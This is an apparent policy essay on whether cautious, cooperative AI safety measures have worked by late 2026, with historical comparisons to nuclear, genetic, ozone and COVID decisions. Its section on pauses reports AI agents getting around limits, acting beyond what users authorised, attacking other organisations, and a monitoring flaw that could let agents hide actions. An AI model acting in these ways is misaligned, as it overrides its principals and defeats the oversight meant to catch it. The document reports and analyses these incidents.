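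The argument is weaker here than in the story about poison because, by the time the glut ends, governments have already paid to set up the limit and have learned whether companies obey it. Someone could sensibly keep a speed limit that works while opposing the introduction of one that might not. The test is still useful because it separates objections to slower development from objections to the cost or risk of setting up a limit. A person who would keep a working limit has only the second kind of objection.

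Failing either test doesn't show that a person is wrong, or which way to move. Someone might think that slowing down and speeding up are equally likely to be improvements, and by the same amount. They would then expect no gain from a change on average, so even a small drawback to the transition itself would be a good reason to keep the present pace. But if going too fast could cause a catastrophe and going too slowly would only delay benefits, the argument from risk favours a slower pace over the present one.

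People can also become attached to whatever seems achievable. Nebel discusses the case of Erin, who wants to be a great dancer. After years of rejection, she becomes a painter and trains herself to prefer painting. This may be good for her, but it doesn't show that a painter's life is better. Someone in AI policy who gives up on an international treaty may be right to work on something else. If they also start calling a treaty undesirable, they need a separate argument, because poor odds of success aren't evidence that success would be bad.

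### Signs of prudence and signs of bias

The results surprised Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students. Most accepted that people in general favoured the default but were slightly sceptical that they would do so themselves. Asking people whether they are biased is therefore unlikely to help much, and looking at how they argue is more useful. The signs below are more typical of prudence than of bias, though they don't prove anything on their own. They apply equally to people who favour drastic action.

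- **They can say what would change their mind.** "I would support a compulsory pause if two developers lost control of a model in the same year" is a position that events can test. "The time isn't right" is not. The condition also has to be something that could happen before it is too late to act, and a deadline makes it harder to ignore.
- **They estimate the cost of inaction.** A cautious adviser might say that waiting a year has a 5% to 15% chance of making a treaty impossible. The estimate may be poor, but others can challenge it. Someone who lists ten ways a treaty could fail and never mentions the hazard of delay has examined only one side.
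- **They ask for the same evidence on both sides.** It is inconsistent to reject a licensing law because nobody has proved that it would work, while relying on a voluntary accord that nobody has proved to work either. Supporters of the law should also meet the standard they set for the accord.
- **They would hold the same view if the default were different.** A committee could borrow Samuelson and Zeckhauser's method by asking half its members whether to introduce a law and the other half whether to repeal it, supposing it already existed. If most members would neither introduce it nor repeal it, and the cost of changing the law doesn't explain this, the default is probably influencing them.
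- **They object to something specific.** A person who fears that a treaty's inspectors would leak trade secrets can say which safeguards would satisfy them. If supporters add those safeguards and the person immediately finds a new objection, and then another, the treaty's details probably aren't the real problem.

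## What have modest and cooperative AI safety measures achieved so far?

By December 2026, modest and cooperative measures had led frontier developers to give outside evaluators access, disclose incidents and pause some of their work for weeks at a time. The measures had not produced a lasting slowdown, and developers could withdraw most of these concessions.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's promise to pause

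In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter was not binding, and the leading labs continued training.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers had no good use for the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

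This is a reasonable argument about research, but a pause can have other uses. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow frontier development deliberately. A pause in 2023 might have given governments a reason to start building them, even if researchers had learned little from it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out extra safeguards that the company must introduce as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would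 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The pledge bound only Anthropic, which could rewrite it. Anthropic weakened it for cases where rivals are close, which is when restraint most disadvantages a company in a race. This is some of the best evidence that voluntary promises fail under competition. But later the same year, Anthropic delayed its next model even though the pledge no longer required it to.

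Anthropic also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said it would spend several months bringing together governments, researchers and competitors to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

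### A request for the means to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for less than the 2023 letter had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The modest request won unusual support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credits the careful drafting, which let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. He would have liked more explicit language about extinction but thinks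 fewer people would have signed.

Support varied between companies. Soon after publication, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Many signatories were senior, including chief scientists and company founders. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was notably absent.

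Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too soft. The signatories began by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he argued, someone would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising how it might improve commutes. But he welcomed the signatories' admission that society might need to buy time.

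The US government has done only a little of what the signatories asked. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but wouldn't let either country check whether the other had slowed down. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

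### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in three months, both times after its AI systems got around the limits on them. In August it stopped some frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September and resumed on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

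OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Outside reviewers helped show why such pauses might be needed. During a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

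Anthropic's first pauses, in August, were narrower. It halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the autumn it delayed the pretraining of its next model, held back the general release of some new frontier models, and postponed full internal use of another.

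In Gan's model, a pause reduces the danger only if the developer uses it for safety research. Anthropic says it used its pause to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. If those people stay in their new jobs, the pause could have a lasting effect even though Anthropic plans to resume training in January.

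But Anthropic continued much of its ordinary work. Its researchers kept running smaller experiments, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his September essay and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

Outsiders also can't check how long the delay was, because only Anthropic knew its original schedule. According to the same blog post, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The author believes that something was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That makes the delay fairly credible, but Anthropic is the only source for the figure of six weeks.

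Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that, although he says the company may lengthen it.

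Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to slow down hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Anthropic's proposal to slowing to 85. He assumes that AI able to improve itself would need six more generations to become extremely powerful, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, which is useful time for testing but short for solving problems that researchers have worked on for years.

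### Amodei's plan and the outside evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

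Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which a company can take alone. He regards it as the basis for the others, since nobody can rely on a promise to slow down unless they can check that it is being kept. He points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

The first step has made the most progress. Altman promised that OpenAI would take it too, and in October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The following month METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up improvements to Anthropic's models. The findings, which depended on internal data that Anthropic chose to share, give the public better evidence for deciding whether stronger measures are needed.

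The companies haven't kept the whole promise, however. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says they are admitting evaluators without giving them the full access of an employee. He thinks this is partly because they want to protect valuable technical secrets and partly because full access would be expensive and inconvenient. He still thinks the arrangement does some good.

The other two steps have met more resistance. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The plan does include keeping advanced chips from China, so Chinese leaders would have to cooperate with people who openly want to stay ahead of them. The plan's supporters also interpreted it differently. Outlook India reported that Musk endorsed it but said research was unlikely to slow, and suggested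 that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. A company that did only this could keep using its strongest models to build stronger ones.

### The White House accord and state laws

In the single-page accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an outside auditor and to have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

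Trump's AI accord has no legal force, though he called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and doesn't name the auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also doesn't explain what the auditors should test. Avani Desai argued in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the deal has a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest because her company sells assessments of this kind, but the question is a good one. An AI company that can choose its own auditor and decide what the auditor examines can pass an audit without becoming much safer.

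The accord's greatest success was getting all six companies to sign, including xAI, which had been missing from the July letter. But they may have signed in large part because the accord requires so little. The companies accepted the principle that outsiders should check their work, and campaigners can now hold them to it, but none agreed to train or release anything more slowly.

State laws don't need each company's agreement. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 are both modest but binding. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with it alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that companies will write one document for the law and another for real use. He worries that careless companies could satisfy a reporting law without changing how they work. A binding law that requires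 only paperwork can therefore be as weak as a voluntary promise, though companies can't withdraw from it.

Congress could also override state laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states have led AI regulation so far, and that politicians in Washington are still debating whether federal law should replace state rules. Amodei wants any federal law on AI safety to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress instead replaced strong state laws with a weak national one, companies could be released from existing obligations.

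### Did AI progress slow down?

The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. The table uses scores from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The yearly rates follow from the scores and release dates.

| Model | Released | Score | Average rise per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
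| **GPT-4** | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| **o1** | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 9.5 points |
| **GPT-5** | August 2025 | 150 | About 11.5 points |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | September 2026 | 167 | About 16 points |

The scores show no sign of a slowdown up to September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the differences between the later rows may not be meaningful. Progress was faster after 2024 than in the year after the pause letter. Modest measures didn't stop frontier AI from advancing at a historically fast rate in those years, whatever else they achieved.

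The index can't yet show whether the recent pauses worked. Developers usually finish training a model well before they release it, so a pause in August could hardly have affected a model released in early September. Anthropic's delay won't affect any scores before the postponed model's original release date.

The effects may also be too small to see. If the frontier score rises 16 points a year, stopping all progress for six weeks would lower it by just under 2 points at any later date. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the effect would be about a tenth of a point. Epoch's figures for o1 differ by 0.4 points between two editions of the index. A small pause could therefore fail to show up in the index, but a slowdown of a year or more, as Amodei wants, should be obvious.

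OpenAI plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If other companies did the same, outsiders could see changes in the pace of progress without waiting for each new release.

### Could the companies just stop?

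Some critics find it absurd for the people building AI to warn that it is advancing too quickly. When Altman called for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, Landymore joked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that it was a pity nobody could do anything about it. Häggström compares AI development to driving in fog and advises stopping the car.

The companies answer that none of them can stop alone. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, wrote that the world must coordinate a slowdown because nobody is willing to stop alone.

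The pauses show that a company can stop some of its training for a few weeks. The companies' answer is more convincing for a long halt, during which a developer could lose its lead. Grace's games suggest that a company stopping alone helps only if others follow or if its own work is adding to the danger. A company whose agents are attacking other organisations meets the second condition, so it can make the world safer by stopping them, whatever its rivals do.

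Competition also doesn't explain every shortfall. Anthropic could give evaluators fuller access without waiting for a rival to go first, although it would have to trust them with its secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI could also say in more detail what would make them stop. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to recognise that situation in time.

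Scott Alexander has asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The question helps separate what the companies can't do from what they don't want to do. Amodei hasn't answered directly, but only one of the three reasons he has given for opposing a pause is about rivals. The others are the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, so he might reject a worldwide halt even if he could have one. "None of us can stop alone" is a fair reply to critics who want Anthropic to halt tomorrow, but it doesn't fully describe Amodei's position.

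### Did cooperation fail, or did it make the pauses possible?

On one reading, the record confirms the passivity objection. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when keeping it might have meant falling behind. Developers promised evaluators employee-like access and then gave them less. Everyone signed the accord, but it left every company free to train as fast as before. Meanwhile, the frontier score kept rising. Safety advocates spent years seeking the companies' agreement, and the commitments they got were weakest where they would have burdened the companies most.

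On the other reading, the companies responded to danger as well as they did because of years of cooperation. People who care about safety held senior positions when the incidents happened. METR and Redwood already knew how to investigate an AI company, and OpenAI was willing to let them in. The July letter would have carried less weight without the chief scientists and founders who signed it, many of whom might not have signed a harsher one.

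Amodei describes one way cooperation could spread good practice. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of something responsible it has done, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators fits that account. However, Mowshowitz worries that candidates may exaggerate their reasons to please Anthropic.

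The July letter offers some further support, since the share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI risk. But worried people may have chosen to work there, and they might have campaigned just as effectively from outside. Founding Anthropic may also have sped up the race, so we can't conclude from the signatures that it was worthwhile.

A third explanation is that incidents did more than either cooperation or campaigning, and the order of events favours it. OpenAI paused after its own systems misbehaved, and Amodei cited the most serious incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Anthropic's autumn delay is a partial exception, because Amodei says no incident at the company prompted it. Sceptics suspect commercial motives, since warnings about powerful AI can also advertise it, and Anthropic was about to list its shares.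 These explanations are compatible. An incident may create the pressure to act, and earlier cooperation may determine whether the company hides the problem or calls in METR.

Still, the two readings agree that cooperation has been good at producing information, such as incident reports and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, and much less successful at producing limits that last when they become burdensome. That record should be fairly encouraging to someone who thinks the main problem is ignorance about the danger, but not to someone who thinks it is the race.

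### What would bolder demands have done?

We can't tell from the record what would have happened if safety advocates had demanded more, because they made modest and bold demands at the same time, to the same companies and governments. So we can't judge whether the caution norms held back something better.

Bold demands haven't succeeded so far either. Over 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and MIRI has campaigned for an international ban. Neither effort has led to a moratorium or a ban. This is weak evidence against bold demands, because they might have achieved more with the money, talent and political contacts that went into modest ones.

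The two kinds of demand may also have affected each other. Calls for a ban may have helped the moderates succeed by making the July letter look reasonable to company executives. The accord, in turn, may have taken pressure off politicians who would otherwise have passed a law, much as Hagmann's "nudge" reduced support for a carbon tax. Nobody can measure either effect from the outcome alone.

It is also unclear what these measures should fairly be compared with. Defenders of the caution norms tend to imagine that safety advocates had refused to work with the companies, in which case OpenAI might have had nobody inside arguing for a pause, and the agents' misbehaviour might have stayed secret. Critics tend to imagine that the same advocates had spent the years since 2023 building support for a treaty, in which case governments might already have had inspectors in place when the incidents occurred.

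Some upcoming decisions could provide better evidence than past events do. In January 2027, Anthropic must decide whether its safety work is good enough to resume pretraining. If it extends the delay while OpenAI continues training, that would be a strong sign that voluntary restraint can survive competition. If it resumes on schedule, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the safety work succeeded or Anthropic gave in to competitive pressure.

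## What happened when drastic measures were taken or refused in other fields?

Nobody can rerun the last few years of AI policy with bolder demands, so it helps to look at other fields where governments and scientists had to choose between drastic action and restraint, long enough ago that we can judge their choices. Two of the cases concern nuclear weapons, and the others concern genetic engineering, the ozone layer and COVID-19.

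### Preventive war against the Soviet Union

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one several years earlier than American intelligence had expected. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Some people in the West concluded that the United States should use its advantage before losing it.

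The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. According to Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell*, he said in a 1948 speech that fighting after the Soviet Union had the bomb would be morally worse than fighting before, because a war with atomic weapons on only one side would end sooner and kill fewer people. An obituary in *Life* magazine quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, as asking why anyone who would bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow shouldn't do it today.

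In 1950, Time's *Background For War* summarised the strategic case against delay. American superiority would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink. Even if American factories kept making more bombs than Soviet ones, the extra bombs would add little once each side had enough for a decisive attack.

President Truman publicly rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union in September 1950, and the air force suspended the head of its war college for talking about an attack. The government had practical as well as moral reasons to refuse. In 1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs. A secret military study the following year estimated that the planned atomic attack could kill 2.7 million people without making the Soviet Union surrender or stopping its army from advancing into Western Europe. So a preventive war could have failed even when the United States had its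 best opportunity.

Refusing to start a preventive war led to a long arms race and several close calls, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but not to nuclear war. That doesn't prove refusing was safe, because even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1949, the world would have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. But a preventive war would almost certainly have killed millions of people.

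Scholars still disagree about what Russell was proposing. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted to use a conditional threat to prevent war. Perkins calls the proposal a conditional form of preventive war, though he says Russell apparently believed war wouldn't be necessary. But when a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996).

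The expected loss from threatening war depends on how likely the other side is to give in. If a war would cause a loss of 100, a threat with a 10% chance of leading to war has an expected loss of 10, and one with a 60% chance has an expected loss of 60. Russell's confidence that the Soviet Union would give in looks optimistic, because its leaders had already rejected international control and were secretly building a bomb.

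### Israel's strike on Osirak

In the late 1970s France was building Osirak, a large research reactor near Baghdad, for Iraq. Saddam Hussein had publicly called its purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and in December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build one, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. It hadn't started operating, and Israel argued that bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

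Experts disagreed widely about how dangerous the reactor was. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Reiter reports these estimates of what the reactor could make, which are enough to work out how long Iraq would have needed:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| **CIA** | 1 kg | 5 years |
| **Iraq** | 2 kg | 2½ years |
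| **France** | 4 kg | 15 months |
| **Israel** | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Israel had the highest estimate and was the country that acted, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But it also had more to fear from an Iraqi bomb than the other countries did, so it had reason to act on weaker evidence.

Reiter thinks Iraq could hardly have made a bomb's worth of plutonium at the Osirak reactor unnoticed, because its staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times with French technicians on site every day. If France had found out, it would have stopped supplying fuel. Roger Richter, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, was less confident in inspections. Critics of the inspection plans pointed out that Iraq had kept the agency's inspectors out for months in 1980 and could have blinded the cameras by claiming it needed a wartime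 blackout.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the Osirak strike forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Before the strike, its nuclear work had been "directionless and disorganized", in a phrase quoted by the Arms Control Association. Afterwards, Saddam committed to increasing the number of scientists and the funding tenfold, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

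The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it, rather than the strike, ended Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel couldn't have counted on that war, which followed Saddam's mistake of invading Kuwait. Many politicians still consider the strike a success, and Iraq did have no bomb in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, thought the strike delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years, and Dick Cheney thanked the pilots for making the Gulf War easier.

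Researchers also disagree about how much of a weapons programme Iraq had before 1981. The order that Reiter describes is hard to reconcile with Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the covert programme didn't yet exist. Arms Control Wonk (2005) checked Reiter's sources and reported that Iraqi scientists unanimously denied that Osirak was part of a secret weapons programme, although people who had worked for Saddam might have had reasons to play down their earlier work. Both accounts could be right if the order led only to undirected work. In either case, after Israel destroyed a reactor that foreigners could monitor, Iraq replaced it with work hidden from them.

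### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to do this with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals, using a bacterium related to ones that live in the human gut. Nobody knew whether the modified bacteria would be dangerous or could spread, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues raised the alarm.

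In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and the use of weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

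As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the 1974 pause, which lasted about seven months, close to the six months that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked of AI labs. Part of the difference in outcome is that Berg and his colleagues were giving up experiments they wanted to do themselves, while the 2023 letter mainly asked other people to stop. The 1974 pause was also narrow and led to a meeting to decide what came next. It was bold but reversible and consensual, so it broke only one of the three caution norms.

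Given what biologists knew in 1974, it was worth pausing for a few months to find out whether the danger was real. James Watson, who signed Berg's letter, later said the pause was a mistake because the danger was imaginary, but that is easier to say with hindsight.

Another criticism, from the historian Susan Wright, is that scientists at Asilomar reduced the issue to laboratory safety, which allowed them to keep control of it and avoid stricter laws. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. An agreement among the people who do the work can be quick and well informed, but those people also decide what it covers.

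Berg doubted that others could easily repeat his success. In 2008 he wrote that scientists at public institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. By 2023, companies already dominated frontier AI.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers hadn't settled its cause when governments met in Montreal in September 1987. Twenty-four countries and the European Community still agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by about the end of the century.

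The treaty required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of members that also accounted for at least half of consumption could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it. Under a unanimity rule, the most reluctant country could have vetoed the change. Members agreed in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries.

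The treaty also made joining attractive even to countries that didn't much care about ozone. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later many products that contained them, so outsiders lost more trade as more countries joined. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it.

Countries have since phased out nearly all of the chemicals that the treaty controls. In 2022 a UN scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Cheating did occur, but scientists could detect it by sampling the air, without asking any government to let in inspectors. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and others traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

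The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler questioned in 1997 how much the Montreal Protocol had achieved. Many countries cut CFCs before it required them to, by amounts that roughly matched their wealth and self-interest, so the treaty may only have formalized cuts they would have made anyway. This argument fits the early cuts by rich countries best, and is less able to explain why almost every country later gave up CFCs entirely. Scott Barrett, another economist, gives more credit to the treaty's trade rules.

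Many replacements for CFCs became cheap only after companies knew that limits were coming, although some accounts say that governments could act because DuPont, the largest producer, expected to profit from selling replacements. Some electronics manufacturers that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards switched to water or found that they didn't need to clean the boards at all. A government that waits for a cheap alternative before setting limits may therefore wait longer than it needs to.

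Acting early also caused a problem, because some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members amended the treaty to cut those too, and it helped that they already had a way to correct the mistake.

### A week earlier in March 2020

Ozone loss took decades, but early COVID-19 infections could double in three or four days. At that rate, infections grow about fourfold during a week spent waiting to learn more. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* concludes that policymakers have effectively no time to learn about such a disease before deciding. It also finds that if people can tolerate a measure only once and briefly, starting it near the epidemic's peak prevents the most infections, because starting earlier leaves more people to catch the disease once it ends. Acting early is therefore most useful when people can sustain the measure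 or follow it with something else.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated what earlier action would have saved. They used reported cases, deaths and people's movements to estimate how fast the virus was spreading in each American county from 15 March. They then reran the epidemic in a computer model with the same sequence of changes one or two weeks earlier. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* gives these figures for deaths avoided by 3 May:

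| | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 32,335 (49%) | 59,351 (91%) |
| **New York area** | 16,950 (78%) | 21,175 (97%) |

An earlier version of the study put the national saving from acting one week earlier at 54%, with a range of 44% to 64%, according to the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health. That range covers only the uncertainty inside the model. The model assumes that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier as they did in reality, which Pei and colleagues acknowledge is idealised. According to UnHerd, the same problem applies to Britain, where people became frightened partly by watching Italy and China, and no government could easily have frightened them sooner.

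The UK government introduced voluntary Covid restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The official inquiry later said modelling had "established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected on behalf of the UK's statistics regulator that this overstated the certainty. He also found that the model had started both the voluntary restrictions and the lockdown earlier, so the 23,000 wasn't an estimate of the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. The inquiry's secretary, Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

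Wood and Wit (2021) went much further in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, concluding that the model behind the British figure gave no sound basis for estimating how many deaths a different lockdown date would have prevented. That model allowed the trend in transmission to change on only 12 dates, chosen to match government announcements and policies. Wood and Wit rebuilt it so that transmission could change smoothly at any time, and corrected some of its assumptions about how the disease progresses. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown.

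They didn't claim that lockdowns had no effect. Their result suggests that milder measures accounted for more of the effect than the original model implied, which weakens the case for a drastic lockdown but not the case for acting early. Delaying modest steps can leave only drastic ones. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, according to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*.

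Lockdowns also did serious harm. Wood and Wit cite a UNICEF estimate that containment measures led to about 150,000 extra child deaths in India. Other research hasn't settled how much the timing of lockdowns mattered. *Struggling to estimate the effects of policies on coronavirus outcomes* notes that most studies fail to separate the effects of policy from those of voluntary changes in behaviour. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that timing generally shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day, but that regions that acted late took much longer to reach their peak. Rapid growth in cases is a sound reason to act early, but nobody knows the number of lives saved nearly as precisely as the figure "32,335" suggests.

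### Does confrontation help a campaign?

Campaigners also have to choose how confrontational to be. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that far more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, and that soldiers and officials are more likely to change sides when they don't feel under attack.

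Critics question how campaigns were divided into violent and nonviolent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that protesters in many supposedly nonviolent campaigns threw stones, fought the police or burned property. Groups may also turn to violence where peaceful protest has little chance, which would make violence look less effective than it is. The advantage of peaceful campaigns may not last. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, though only about 8% of violent ones had.

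These campaigns also had different aims from AI safety groups, which want to pass laws about a technology. The campaigns were trying to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence. Their results give campaigners good reason to involve many people and reject violence, but little guidance on whether to demand a ban or better reporting.

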